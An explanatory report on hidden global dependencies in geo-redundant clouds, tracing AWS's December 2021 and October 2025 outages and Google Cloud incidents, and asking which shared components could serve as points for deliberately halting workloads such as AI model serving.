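# Hidden global dependencies in geo-redundant clouds as possible halt points

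## Regions, control planes and what it means to halt a cloud workload

In cloud computing, customers rent servers, storage and software over the internet from companies that own the data centers. The largest providers, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, group their data centers into regions, each in one part of the world, and build the regions to fail independently. A customer that needs its workload (the programs and data it keeps in the cloud) to run without interruption can pay to run copies in several regions. This is called geo-redundancy, and customers buy it expecting the copies elsewhere to keep running if one region fails.

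Cloud regions sometimes depend on one another. Late on 19 October 2025, a fault struck AWS's region in Northern Virginia. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), servers already running there stayed healthy. Yet for about an hour and a half, customers of Redshift, AWS's data-warehouse service, could not run queries under their AWS user accounts in any region in the world. This happened because a defect made Redshift call a service in Virginia to look up a user's groups, wherever the customer's database was. Some customers also got errors when they tried to sign in to the management console for regions far from Virginia. A company with a working copy of its systems in Frankfurt could therefore still depend on Virginia.

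The explanation lies in which parts of a cloud the provider duplicates in each region, and which parts it runs once.

### How a provider divides its cloud

Suppose an online shop serves its European customers from AWS's region in Ireland. *AWS Fault Isolation Boundaries* (AWS, 2024) describes a region as a set of at least three separate sites, called availability zones, within one geographic area. Each zone consists of one or more data centers with their own power and networking. Zones in a region are up to about 100 km apart, far enough that one flood or power cut should not affect two of them, but close enough that databases in two zones can stay synchronized with a delay of a few milliseconds. If a flood closes one zone, the shop keeps running on its servers in the others.

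While planning Ireland, its second region, AWS considered a seamless worldwide network in which its storage service would have worked as one system, readable and writable from either side of the Atlantic. *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS*, a 2018 post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's technology chief Werner Vogels, explains that AWS dropped the idea because errors could have spread from one region to the next and the regions could not have stood in for each other.

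A partition is a set of regions with its own identity system. AWS's commercial regions form one partition, its Chinese regions another, and the GovCloud regions a third. The shop can use the same access key in Ireland and Virginia, but not in Beijing.

Each service is also divided into a control plane and a data plane. The control plane creates, changes, lists and deletes resources. When the shop orders ten more servers before a sale, the control plane finds physical machines with room, connects the servers to the network, attaches disks and issues credentials. The data plane does the everyday work, such as running the servers that already show customers product pages. Both terms come from network routers, in which the data plane moves packets and the control plane sets the rules for where they go. Control planes are more complex and so tend to fail more often than data planes, which is one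 reason AWS keeps the two separate.

Most AWS services have both planes in every region, but a global service usually has its control plane in a single region and its data plane spread across the world. Identity and Access Management (IAM), the AWS service that decides who may do what, works this way. When the shop hires a clerk and creates a login, the change goes through Virginia, whichever region the shop uses. When the clerk later opens a stored file in Ireland, systems in Ireland check the permission. Several other AWS services work this way too, so a failure in Virginia can stop customers elsewhere from making changes, while what they already have is designed to keep working. The Redshift defect broke that design because an everyday query depended on a call to Virginia.

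### Static stability

The design principle behind this separation is static stability, which means that a system keeps working, without any changes, while a dependency is down. AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* explains how the company applies it to EC2, its server rental service. The physical machine running each rented server keeps a local copy of all the information it needs to route network traffic. If the control plane fails, the machine receives no updates about added servers or new firewall rules, but traffic that flowed before the failure continues to flow. A rented server can also reboot without the control plane.

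Customers can build the same property into their own workloads by paying for spare capacity. In the AWS whitepaper's example, a workload needs six servers and has three zones to run them in. Two servers per zone would normally be enough, but the customer runs three per zone, or nine in all, which is 50 percent more than the workload requires. When a zone fails, the remaining six carry the load without anyone having to launch new servers.

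A workload needs less spare capacity to survive the loss of one zone when it is spread across more zones. If it needs *N* servers and runs in *z* zones, it must keep *N*/(*z* − 1) servers in each zone, or *Nz*/(*z* − 1) in total. The customer therefore pays for 100% more capacity than the workload needs with two zones, 50% more with three, and about 33% more with four.

It is cheaper to run six servers and launch replacements when a zone fails, and many recovery plans assume this approach. But new servers take time to start and configure, and the remaining ones may be overloaded in the meantime. The plan also depends on the control plane working when it is most likely to be impaired, and on the other zones having spare capacity. On 20 October 2026 a power failure shut down one zone of Google Cloud's London region. Google Cloud (2026) reported that the redirected work saturated the neighboring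 zones, so some customers' attempts to move failed for lack of capacity. Control systems serving the whole region also kept calling components in the failed zone and timed out, and some customers running in the healthy zones were affected as well.

The same reasoning applies to whole regions. AWS's design guidance entry *REL11-BP05 Use static stability to prevent bimodal behavior* warns that launching replacements after the loss of a region depends on spare resources in the other regions. If an operator keeps data but no running servers in a second region, failing over to it requires the control plane to start them.

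Static stability also makes a cloud hard to stop. When the control plane fails, a customer's servers keep running, and the customer loses the ordinary means of deleting them.

### What the regions still share

DNS, the Domain Name System, translates a name such as a shop's web address into the numerical address of a machine. Route 53, AWS's DNS service, answers these lookups from hundreds of sites, and the loss of one site does not affect the others. Changing an answer, however, is a control-plane operation that goes through Virginia. This matters mainly in a disaster, when the obvious way to move shoppers from a broken region to a healthy one is to edit the DNS record. A customer who plans to move shoppers from Ireland to Frankfurt this way therefore depends on Virginia. Creating a load balancer (which spreads requests over many servers) or a managed database also writes a DNS record, so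 these steps need the same control plane in any region. AWS re:Post's *Reducing Control Plane Dependencies in US-EAST-1* recommends setting up both destinations beforehand and letting automatic health checks, which belong to the data plane, choose between them.

DNS changes also take effect with a delay. Computers store an answer for a set time before looking it up again, so they can go on using a wrong answer after it has been corrected. In October 2025, some customers could not reconnect to AWS's database service until fifteen minutes after engineers had restored its DNS information.

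Temporary credentials are short-lived keys that software must renew to keep using cloud services. They improve security because a stolen key soon stops working. AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* states that they last from a few minutes to several hours, after which AWS refuses every request made with them. The Security Token Service (STS) issues new ones from endpoints in many regions, but the default setting described in the AWS whitepaper sent requests from AWS's own programming tools to Virginia. Software in Ireland with that setting would keep working at the start of a Virginia outage, then begin to fail as its keys expired.

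A short test can easily miss this dependency, making the workload look statically stable when it can run for only a few hours without the issuing service. Suppose each machine's key lasts six hours, and the machines renew at staggered times, each only when its key expires. If the issuing service failed for ten minutes, about one machine in 36 would be left without a valid key. A two-hour failure would affect a third of the machines, and a six-hour failure would affect all of them.

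Policy data can link regions even where no region calls another. In every region, Google Cloud runs a program named Service Control, which reads a regional database to check each incoming request against the customer's permissions and quotas (limits on use). Because quotas apply worldwide, Google copied changes to all of these databases almost at once. On 12 June 2025 an entry with blank fields went out this way, and the program crashed in region after region. According to Google's report, which its customer Ventrata reposted in full as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google had taken the usual precaution of releasing new code for the program one region at a time. But the faulty part of that code did not run until the policy data arrived, and the data reached every region within seconds.

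Regions can therefore depend on a single location, such as a control plane in Virginia, or on content that reaches every region at the same time. Distance between regions protects against neither dependency. A customer can sometimes design around the first by preparing everything in advance. Only the provider can prevent the second, since no customer could have kept Google's blank fields out of a region.

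### Failing open and failing closed

Whether a broken check stops the work behind it depends on the check's design. When a check cannot finish, it lets requests through if it fails open and refuses them if it fails closed. Electric door locks involve the same design choice, since some unlock in a power cut so that people can get out and others stay locked.

After the June 2025 outage, Google promised to rebuild Service Control to fail open, so that requests still go through if a check breaks. When a quota check fails open, a few customers might exceed their limits for an hour, which does little harm. Failing open is more dangerous for an identity check, because it would admit anyone who made a request while the check was broken. Expired credentials fail closed, and it is hard to see how they could safely fail open.

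Failing open works only if the system can recognize a failure. AWS had built its Support Center, where customers report problems, to skip an account check whenever the check did not respond successfully. But during the October 2025 outage, the system behind the check returned invalid responses, which the Support Center treated as valid. According to AWS, this locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

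Checks that fail closed are more useful for deliberately stopping a workload, because withholding an answer is enough to stop it. To use a check that fails open, someone would have to make it return refusals.

### What "halt" can mean

A halt point is a shared component whose deliberate stopping would stop a workload in every region at once. Interest in halt points comes from AI. A company can serve one model from machines in many data centers, and turning off one server then leaves the others working, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* observed in September 2026. Proposals for emergency stops range from automated monitoring to chips that need a license to run, whereas a dependency shared between regions would already exist, though not by design. The October 2025 outage gives some reason to think that stopping such a dependency could work. The AI search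 company Perplexity went down along with much else, as Sayer (2025) reported in *AWS DNS error hits DynamoDB, causing problems for multiple services and customers*. But an outage notice on a website shows only that users were having trouble, not whether the machines behind the site had stopped.

"Halt" covers at least four different events:

1. No new machines start. The control plane refuses or fails to launch them, while those already running carry on. This happened in Virginia in October 2025.
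2. Users cannot reach the service. The machines are up, but a DNS fault, a failed login or a broken policy check stands in the way.
3. Running machines stop. The London zone that lost power in October 2026 is a plain case.
4. The workload cannot come back. Something has stopped it, and a restart needs a launch, a credential or a DNS change that is unavailable.

In practice, one kind of halt can occur without the others. A long calculation with no outside users could keep running through the second kind. The first does no immediate harm to a workload of fixed size, but it will harm one that grows with demand, and it turns into the fourth as machines fail or expire without replacement. This happened to some Redshift databases in Virginia. Their credentials expired, automatic repair tried to replace the machines they ran on, and no replacements would launch. AWS finished restoring the databases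 more than a day after the DNS fault ended.

To assess any outage, we need to know which of the four occurred and whether the people responding could still sign in, see what was happening and change it. That ability to act matters even more in a deliberate halt, because whoever orders one needs to be able to limit it to its target and lift it afterwards. Responders can easily lose this ability in an accident. In June 2025, Google took about an hour to post its first public notice because the outage had also taken down the system that publishes such notices. Some customers could not see their own workloads because their monitoring also ran on Google Cloud.

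AWS advises customers to prepare a "break-glass" account, an administrator's login with its permissions set up in advance and its password locked in a vault. This login would still work if IAM's control plane failed, because existing logins do. It would be useless if the customer had left its permissions to be added in the emergency, since adding permissions is a control-plane action. A company's own rules can cause the same problem. Many companies restrict their staff to a few approved regions, and AWS keeps enforcing the restriction while the control plane that manages it is down. Nobody at the company can lift the restriction until that control plane recovers, even to move the workload somewhere safe.

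## AWS, December 2021: an internal network failure and the services run from one region

On 7 December 2021, almost four years before the October 2025 outage, a different fault in Virginia left customers' servers running but took away much of their ability to make changes. It began at 7:30 AM Pacific time and lasted about seven hours. Fortune (2021) reported problems with Amazon's Alexa voice assistant and shopping app, and Fierce Network listed Netflix, Venmo and Disney+ among the services users complained about. Yet AWS (2021) stated in a summary published three days later that the event had not affected running EC2 servers.

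### How the internal network failed

AWS ran two networks in the region. The main one carried customers' applications and most AWS services. An internal network carried services that many others need, including monitoring, internal DNS, authorization and parts of EC2's control plane. Networking devices connected the two. Because so much depended on this connection, AWS had put the devices in several places and given them ample capacity.

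At 7:30 AM an automated process began adding capacity to an AWS service on the main network. This triggered unexpected behavior in many programs on the internal network, and the connections they opened overwhelmed the devices linking the two networks. Messages between the networks slowed down or failed, and the programs' retries added to the congestion. AWS did not identify the service or the behavior.

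A made-up example shows how such congestion can outlast its cause. Suppose a device can pass 100 messages a second and normally receives 90. For one minute it receives 150 a second, 50 more than it can pass, so 3,000 messages are left waiting. When traffic returns to normal, the device can clear only 10 of these a second, which takes five minutes. If programs also resend messages that are merely late, the duplicates use some of the device's capacity. Once they take up more than a tenth of it, the device can't handle even the normal traffic, and the congestion may continue until somebody intervenes.

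The usual remedy is back-off, in which a program waits longer after each failed attempt before retrying. AWS's programs had this feature, which AWS described as well tested, but a hidden defect kept it from working properly that morning. The faulty code had been in use for many years without causing this problem. Spreading the devices over separate places protects against a fire or a power cut, but it did not protect against excess traffic.

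The congestion had eased considerably by 1:34 PM, and all the devices had recovered by 2:22 PM. AWS switched off the automated scaling that had triggered the event and expected to fix the back-off code within two weeks.

### What stopped and what kept running

From 7:33 AM, customers had trouble launching EC2 servers or listing the ones they had. Launches did not recover until 2:40 PM. Customers could not create managed databases or virtual desktops, because those services launch EC2 servers. Existing load balancers stayed healthy, but setting up new ones and adding servers to existing ones took longer.

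Containers, the packages in which many companies run their software, kept running unless they crashed or someone shut them down. Those that stopped could not restart, because restarting needed EC2's control plane. A workload made of containers would therefore have shrunk during the day. If it lost 1 percent of its remaining containers each hour, it would have been about 7 percent smaller after seven hours, or about 30 percent smaller at 5 percent an hour. When launches resumed, so many containers were waiting to start that Fargate, one of AWS's container services, ran short of capacity, and its error rates began to return to normal only at 5:00 PM.

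Route 53 kept answering DNS lookups from its existing records throughout the outage, but customers could not change those records between 7:30 AM and 2:30 PM. Because Route 53 had a single control plane, a company with all its servers in Europe had the same problem as one with servers in Virginia.

Some services also failed in their everyday work. Lambda, which runs a customer's programs on request, operated normally, but many customers used API Gateway to receive requests from the internet and pass them to Lambda. Those requests began to fail because API Gateway's servers needed to communicate with the internal network. After some time without that connection, many of the servers had to be replaced, and the automatic replacement process could not work until EC2's control plane began to recover. API Gateway had largely recovered by 4:37 PM, more than two hours after the network. Amazon Connect,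 a call-center service that relied on API Gateway, had trouble handling phone calls and chats until 4:41 PM.

STS, which issues temporary credentials, also recovered late. It was slow to issue them to people who signed in through certain outside identity providers, which caused login failures at Redshift and other services. STS was back to normal at 4:28 PM, almost nine hours after the fault began. AWS did not explain the extra two hours.

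This outage would have been a weak way to halt a workload. According to AWS, seven hours without a working EC2 control plane did not stop servers that were already running. The outage prevented workloads from growing or replacing lost capacity, and it cut off some of their users. It did the most harm to programs that depended on API Gateway or restarted their containers often.

### Why the repair took most of the day

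AWS's engineers lost their real-time monitoring data almost at once because the monitoring system ran on the congested internal network. They turned to logs and first noticed errors in internal DNS. Every service needs internal DNS, and DNS traffic seemed to be adding to the congestion, so they moved that traffic to other paths, finishing at 9:28 AM. The DNS errors stopped and several services improved, but the network remained congested and the monitoring data did not come back.

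The engineers then tried to find the largest sources of traffic and move them to separate devices, turn off some services that used the network heavily, and add capacity. AWS said progress was slow because the engineers could not see the problem clearly and because the systems they normally used to make changes also ran on the internal network and were impaired. It said they also had to work carefully, since many customers' applications were still working normally and a hasty change could have broken them.

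EventBridge is a service that passes messages between programs when something happens, such as a new order. As one measure to reduce load on the network, the engineers deliberately stopped it from delivering messages at 12:35 PM, then resumed delivery at 2:35 PM. Messages had piled up in the meantime, and delays lasted until 6:40 PM. The two-hour halt thus led to about four more hours of disruption, even though the engineers controlled the service and could end the halt themselves.

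Customers also had trouble seeing what was happening because data from CloudWatch, the service they use to monitor their own systems, arrived late or was lost. Congestion interfered with switching AWS's public status page to a standby region, and the first notice appeared at 8:22 AM. Customers also struggled to open support cases from 7:33 AM to 2:25 PM. AWS promised a new support system that would run in several regions, but customers again lost access to the Support Center in October 2025.

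AWS's summary mentions failed logins to the management console only in Virginia, but evidence from the day points to a wider problem. *AWS Outage Analysis*, by ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet services from many countries, found that users around the world could not reach the console from about 7:30 to 8:50 AM. This was probably because the console's general entrance page ran in Virginia, as stated in an AWS notice that Stokes (2021) copied to an outage mailing list in *AWS east is reporting an outage, seems to be affecting IAM globally*. Customers who knew the separate web address for Oregon could try that instead. In the same discussion, Decherf (2021) reported that he could not manage IAM or Route 53 through the console but that services in other regions seemed to work.

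In a later notice, which the software company Gurobi copied to its own status page, AWS warned of trouble with root logins in every region. The root user is an account's original login and has unrestricted access. Customers could still enter the other regions' consoles with an IAM role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a limited time. A company that had kept its root password for emergencies could therefore have been unable to use it in Frankfurt because of a network fault in Virginia. AWS's notices are better evidence on this point than its later summary, because in them AWS told customers at the time which logins to use.

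### The map AWS published in 2022

AWS began to give customers more explicit warnings. AWS's *Rely on the data plane and not the control plane during recovery* (2022), dated less than four months after the outage, told them not to rely on changing Route 53's routing in an emergency. *AWS Fault Isolation Boundaries*, the whitepaper whose definitions of zones and regions appear above, later gave the full list of shared dependencies. AWS's *Document revisions* (2022) records the whitepaper's publication on 16 November 2022 and a minor revision the following February.

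The whitepaper describes three main ways in which one region can depend on another.

The first is a global service with a single control plane. AWS listed 13 of these, counting public and private DNS separately, with 10 control planes in Virginia and 3 in Oregon. Four of those in Virginia matter most here:

| Service | What customers may be unable to do if its control plane fails | What continues |
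|---|---|---|
| IAM | Create logins and roles; change passwords or permissions | Existing logins and permission checks |
| Organizations, which manages a company's many AWS accounts | Open or close accounts; change company-wide rules | Enforcement of existing rules |
| Route 53 | Add, change or delete DNS records | DNS answers, health checks and automatic switching based on them |
| CloudFront, which stores copies of web content close to users | Change settings; clear outdated copies | Delivery of content; automatic switching to a backup source |

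In every row, the customer keeps what it has already set up but cannot change it. This is static stability applied to globally shared services. A control plane failure therefore also leaves old instructions in force, including any the customer urgently wants to withdraw.

A failure of IAM's commercial control plane does not spread to the other partitions, but they aren't completely separate from the commercial one. Opening a new GovCloud account requires the commercial account system in Virginia, and GovCloud customers can use Route 53's public DNS, whose control plane is also in Virginia.

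The second kind of dependency is a single global operation within a service that otherwise works region by region. The best example is S3, AWS's storage service, which keeps files in containers called buckets. When the whitepaper appeared, no two buckets in the same partition could have the same name. Creating a bucket in Sydney therefore required a check in Virginia that the name was free, and deleting one depended on Virginia too. AWS listed another 24 bucket operations that a failure in Virginia could impair in other regions, including changing who may open a bucket and blocking public access to it. If a company discovered during such a failure that anyone on the internet could read its private files in Sydney, it might have been unable to block access by the usual means.

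AWS listed 15 common services that need Route 53's control plane to create resources, including load balancers, managed databases and the managed version of Kubernetes, a system for running large numbers of containers. Plain EC2 servers aren't on the list. They get their internal names from a DNS system that runs separately in each region, so a customer can launch them in Oregon without relying on the control plane in Virginia.

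The third kind is a default setting, such as the one that sent STS requests to Virginia. Identity Center, which lets a company's staff sign in once for all their AWS accounts, had a default that could send staff through a sign-in address in Virginia even if the company ran Identity Center in Frankfurt. Customers could remove these dependencies by changing their settings, which they could not do with the single control planes or the S3 operations. But they had to know the settings existed, and no fault would alert them until Virginia failed.

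Customers overlook control planes because applications rarely use them to handle ordinary requests, according to *Advice for building resilient systems in AWS* by Capital One, a bank that runs many of its systems on AWS. An application is far more likely to write to an existing database table than to create a new one each time. A company can therefore operate normally for months and learn little about which control planes it will need in an emergency.

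AWS called its list of services that depend on Route 53 incomplete, and its lists of global services do not include the root login, which had failed for customers in every region the year before. AWS could also list only the dependencies it knew about, so the lists could not cover a defect such as Redshift's calls to Virginia in October 2025.

### Which entries still stand

Most of the single control planes are still where AWS originally placed them. AWS's current documentation describes one IAM control plane for all commercial regions, located in Northern Virginia. Organizations still has a single worldwide endpoint for commercial customers, also in Virginia. *Appendix B* of the AWS whitepaper still places CloudFront's control plane there, and the AWS re:Post guide repeats the entry.

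Other entries have partly changed. In regions that AWS enables by default, STS now handles requests to its global endpoint locally. Route 53's control plane still runs in Virginia, but customers can opt to have changes to their public DNS records handled in Oregon during a long failure.

The position is less clear for S3. AWS's *Amazon S3 introduces account regional namespaces for general purpose buckets* (2026) announced that a customer can reserve a set of names for its own use instead of competing with every other customer for them. This reduces the need for a worldwide check on names, but it does not by itself show that S3 has stopped contacting Virginia when a customer creates a bucket. According to AWS's *Namespaces for general purpose buckets*, customers can still create buckets with names from the shared worldwide pool.

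The IAM page, unlike the 2022 map, explains how long a region can operate without Virginia. If a region loses contact with the IAM control plane, long-term access keys continue to work there indefinitely. Software can also keep renewing its temporary credentials through the region's own STS address for at least 24 hours, though AWS promises no more than that. Cutting Virginia off would therefore probably not stop a well-configured workload elsewhere on the first day, and software with long-term keys might never be affected.

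Cutting Virginia off could even protect the workload from being stopped. An administrator who wants to stop a program by removing its permissions has to make the change in Virginia, and IAM then has to copy it to the region where the program runs. AWS warns that recent changes may not take effect in a region that has lost contact, in which case the program would keep its old permissions until contact was restored. A working IAM control plane is therefore more useful for halting a workload than a failed one.

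According to the same page, people responding to an interruption may be unable to complete a login that requires a physical security key, a small device that proves the user's identity. A break-glass login that depends on one might therefore not work when a company needs it.

### A recovery plan that needs Virginia

A firm sells concert tickets from servers in Virginia, which buyers reach through API Gateway. It also keeps servers running in Oregon, with an up-to-date copy of its database. On the morning of 7 December 2021, API Gateway starts to return errors, and the firm decides to move its customers to Oregon using a four-step plan.

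1. *Sign in to the Oregon console.* This should work if the staff use an IAM role and know Oregon's own web address. It may fail if they use the root login or the general entrance page.
2. *Add servers in Oregon.* This works. Oregon has its own EC2 control plane, and the servers' internal names do not depend on Virginia.
3. *Create a load balancer in Oregon to share out the traffic.* This fails or stalls. The firm sends its request to Oregon, but the load balancer needs a public DNS name, and only Route 53's control plane in Virginia can create one.
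4. *Change the website's DNS record to point to the new load balancer.* This fails until 2:30 PM. Even then, some buyers' computers will use the old address until their stored answers expire.

AWS's summary of the outage does not cover new load balancers outside Virginia, so we can only infer from the map that the third step failed. The fourth step certainly failed, because no customer could change a DNS record during those seven hours. AWS later acknowledged in *Announcing Amazon Route 53 Accelerated Recovery for managing public DNS records* that an earlier disruption in Virginia had caused this problem for customers with working systems in several regions.

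The firm's servers in Oregon stay healthy the whole time. They are statically stable, Oregon's copy of IAM checks their permissions, and the database is there too. But the firm has no way to direct buyers' computers to Oregon. Route 53's data plane is still working as designed, so it keeps giving them the last address the firm recorded, which is in Virginia, and sends them to the broken site all day.

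The firm can avoid this by doing the last two steps in advance, with a rule to use Oregon if Virginia fails its health checks. Route 53 runs these checks from eight regions. On the morning of the outage, buyers would start receiving Oregon's address without anyone at the firm making a change.

However, an automatic check can misjudge a partial failure. At the worst point of the outage, 61 percent of ThousandEyes' attempts to reach EC2's web address in Virginia still succeeded. A health check that tests a simple page might keep passing while many buyers cannot complete a purchase. AWS therefore offers a manual switch, the Application Recovery Controller, which lets staff mark a site as unhealthy so that Route 53 stops sending people there. They can use it through any of five regional addresses. AWS's *Appendix A* advises customers to save those addresses beforehand, because looking them up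 is a control-plane operation.

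## AWS, October 2025: an empty DNS record in Virginia

On the night of 19 October 2025, AWS's own software blanked the DNS record for DynamoDB in Virginia. DynamoDB is a database service in which many other AWS services keep the information they need to run. For almost three hours, programs that looked up DynamoDB in Virginia got no address to connect to. AWS had repaired the record by 2:30 in the morning, but parts of the region stayed out of order until the afternoon. In the December 2021 outage, by contrast, Route 53 kept answering lookups, and customers suffered because they could not change their DNS records.

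DW's *Outage at Amazon cloud service unit causes major disruption* (2025) named Duolingo and Snapchat among the affected apps. Gergely's *What caused the large AWS outage?* added Signal, the British tax authority's portal and a brand of internet-connected mattress.

### How the record became empty

DynamoDB has one main public DNS name in each region. The name in Virginia points to hundreds of load balancers, each with hundreds of servers. Some load balancers can handle more traffic than others, so AWS gives each one a weight, a number that sets how often Route 53 returns its address. AWS constantly adds machines and shifts traffic, so the weights keep changing, and software makes nearly all of the changes.

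Two programs divide this work. The Planner monitors the load balancers' health and capacity and writes a plan, which is a text file listing the load balancers that should receive traffic and their weights. The Enactor takes the newest plan and enters it in Route 53. AWS runs three Enactors in three availability zones, all doing the same work, so that the loss of one zone cannot stop DNS changes.

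Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, gave the most detailed account of the failure at an AWS conference later that year. Kazuya published a machine-made transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Howard explained that an Enactor builds a complete new set of records instead of editing the live ones, then points the public name at the new set. The Enactors keep many old sets so that an engineer can undo a bad plan just by pointing the name back at an older set. But the team worried about running out of space for records in Route 53, so after installing a plan, an Enactor also deletes the sets that are far out of date.

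To keep the Enactors from interfering with each other, the team made each one take a lock before changing the records for a name. Only one program can hold a lock at a time. Other AWS teams keep such locks in DynamoDB, but this team stored its locks as text records in Route 53, because a system that may have to repair DynamoDB cannot depend on it. An Enactor that finds the lock taken waits and tries again.

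The failure took six steps. The plan numbers come from Howard's illustration, not from AWS's logs.

1. Enactor A picks up plan 110 and checks that it is newer than the last plan applied. It is, so A starts work.
2. A needs the lock for DynamoDB's main name, but another Enactor holds it. A waits, tries again and finds the lock taken again. This happens several times.
3. The Planner meanwhile writes dozens of newer plans. Enactor B installs plan 145 under every name and begins its clean-up, which looks for plans many generations older than 145.
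4. A finally gets the lock and points the main name at plan 110. It does not repeat the check it made in step 1, which is now badly out of date.
5. B's clean-up finds plan 110, which is old enough to delete, and deletes it.
6. The main name now points at records that no longer exist, and every address behind it disappears at once.

Programmers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when separate programs happen to act in a particular order. The fault would not have appeared if A had been slightly faster or slower.

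Gergely complained that AWS's written summary did not explain why one Enactor had fallen so far behind. Howard conceded that the summary's phrase "unusually high delays" was too vague. He said Enactors normally wait about equally long for the lock, but this one had failed to get it several times in a row. He did not say why. He said most of the new plans dealt with routine capacity changes that could have waited for hours, and that with fewer plans the fault would never have been triggered.

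### Why the automation could not repair itself

After plan 110 was deleted, a safety feature prevented the Enactors from installing a new plan. Whenever an Enactor installs a plan, it also updates a rollback record, which points to the plan it is replacing so that an engineer can return to it quickly. Route 53 makes both changes or neither. After the deletion, the rollback record had no plan to point to, and the Enactors' code could not handle that, so every attempt to install a new plan failed. Without this failure, the outage should have been short, because another Enactor was about to install plan 146.

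All three Enactors ran the same code, so the two spares did not help. The Planner was still writing plans and Route 53 was working normally, but someone had to restore the records by hand.

Lorin Hochstein, on his blog Surfing Complexity (2025), counted five features that combined to cause the failure: the multiple Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing changes and the rollback record. Engineers had added each feature to make the system more reliable, and Hochstein thought each decision sensible.

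Ordinary testing is unlikely to find such a fault, since a test could run a million times without hitting the order of steps that triggers it. A model checker tries every possible order in a simplified model of the system and reports any that breaks a stated rule. Younas (2025) built such a model, with a Planner and competing Enactors, to look for the fault, and *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) translates that model into TLA+, another modeling language.

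AWS made its own TLA+ model after the outage and found that the original design did not contain the race. Small code changes over the years had introduced it, so a model made at the design stage would have passed. Any correct map of a cloud's shared dependencies, including the one AWS published in 2022, can go out of date in the same way, without anyone deciding to change the design.

### Finding the fault and freezing the other regions

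Hundreds of alarms went off for the one small team responsible for DynamoDB's DNS. One alarm pointed directly at the cause, but the engineers needed fifteen minutes to find it among the others. The designers had also named every record with a long random identifier, which made the records hard for a tired person to tell apart. In a statement that day, Amazon said it had traced the problem to DNS by 12:26 AM Pacific time. AWS's later summary gives 12:38 AM, fifty minutes after the record went blank.

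The engineers had practiced for failures that stopped DNS changes, but many of their repair tools depended on a working Enactor. They decided it would be quicker to fix some internal tools first. By 1:15 AM, a temporary measure had let some AWS services reach DynamoDB again, and at 2:25 AM the engineers restored the correct DNS records. Some customers had to wait up to fifteen minutes more because computers had stored the answer that DynamoDB had no address, and they often keep such an answer longer than they would keep an address.

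ThousandEyes, which was measuring from outside AWS, detected lost data at the edge of AWS's network in Virginia at 11:49 PM. By about 12:55 AM the losses had cleared, but attempts to connect to applications were now timing out. A customer testing only the network path would have seen an apparent recovery an hour and a half before AWS restored DynamoDB's records. According to Gergely, companies that published outage notices through Atlassian's Statuspage were also unable to update them.

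AWS ran the same DNS system in every region, so the race condition could have occurred elsewhere. Each region had its own plans and locks, so several were unlikely to fail at once by chance. But AWS did not yet understand the fault, and by 5:38 AM it had switched off the DNS automation worldwide. It had validated a fix by 22 October and installed it in every region by 28 October.

Howard reported no harm to customers from this worldwide stop. The existing records in Route 53 stayed as they were, and DynamoDB had enough capacity without additions. DynamoDB therefore kept running with its DNS automation stopped in every region, although deleting one plan in one region had cut off all its users there. Anyone who wanted to stop DynamoDB through its DNS would have to change its records, which would require a working control plane and the authority to use it.

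### Twelve more hours in Virginia

According to AWS, the whole event lasted fourteen and a half hours, from 11:48 PM to 2:20 PM the next day. The DynamoDB problems accounted for less than three of those hours. Problems with EC2 and services that depended on it took up most of the rest.

EC2 uses a program called the Droplet Workflow Manager to track the physical machines, or "droplets", that host customers' servers. The manager holds a time-limited lease on each droplet, which it maintains by checking the machine's state every few minutes. These checks depend on DynamoDB. They began failing at 11:48 PM, and the leases gradually ran out over the next two and a half hours.

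EC2 does not place new servers on a physical machine that has no lease. Customers who tried to launch servers therefore received an error about insufficient capacity, even though the machines were still there.

When DynamoDB returned at 2:25 AM, the managers began setting up new leases across the region. There were so many machines that attempts timed out before the managers could complete them, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. If a manager could set up 100 leases a minute and attempts expired after ten minutes, it would get through 500 waiting machines in five minutes. With 5,000 waiting, it would set up 1,000 leases before the other 4,000 attempts expired and new ones joined the back of the queue. If it then went through the expired attempts first, it would waste forty minutes, and the new ones would expire too. AWS has not published the real figures, but its managers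 reached a similar state, working constantly without getting closer to finishing.

In comments published by the University of New Hampshire, a researcher whose group studies "metastable failures" said he suspected that the AWS outage was another example. In these failures, a system takes far more effort to restore than it took to disrupt. The launch system fits his description well, since it remained stuck after DynamoDB had returned.

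AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other fixes, its engineers limited the incoming work at 4:14 AM and began restarting some of the managers, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 AM every physical machine in the region had a lease.

Servers could now start, but many had no working network connection. A program called the Network Manager sends each new server the settings it needs to communicate with other servers and the internet. It had hours of delayed changes to distribute, and by 6:21 AM it was falling behind. Until 10:36 AM, a customer might launch a server and then be unable to reach it.

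These delays caused AWS to remove healthy machines from service. A separate system checks the health of AWS's Network Load Balancers and the servers behind them. It was adding new EC2 servers to run these checks, and some began checking before their network settings had arrived. Their checks failed even when the machines they tested were healthy. The load balancers repeatedly removed those machines from DNS and restored them after the next successful check.

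The constant switching overloaded the health-check system and slowed its checks. The delays triggered an automatic rule that moves traffic away from an entire zone. Customers with enough spare servers in the other zones, as in the nine-server example earlier, could handle the redirected traffic, but others saw connections fail.

AWS noticed the problem at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM its engineers switched off the automatic removal, all the healthy machines returned to service, and the connection errors ended. In effect, the engineers had changed the check from failing closed to failing open. AWS has since said it will limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove in this way.

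Meanwhile, the load-balancer fault had brought back problems that AWS had already solved. The credential service STS had recovered at 1:19 AM but returned errors again from 8:31 to 9:59 AM. Callers to companies that used Amazon Connect heard busy tones or silence. Lambda lost some of its internal servers because they were automatically terminated after failed health checks, and it could not readily replace them while EC2 launches were failing. AWS held back Lambda's background jobs to prioritize requests with someone waiting for an answer.

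AWS had also been limiting EC2 launches to keep the recovering systems from collapsing again. It began to relax the limits at 11:23 AM, and launches were back to normal at 1:50 PM. Container services recovered by 2:20 PM. In a statement that day, Amazon said all services had returned to normal at 3:01 PM.

Outages of this length are rare. In InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System*, the consultant Roman Siewko put availability at 99.84 percent for the year to 25 October, which is about 14 hours of downtime, roughly the length of this event. His five-year figure of 99.95 percent corresponds to about 22 hours of downtime over the whole period.

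### What crossed into other regions

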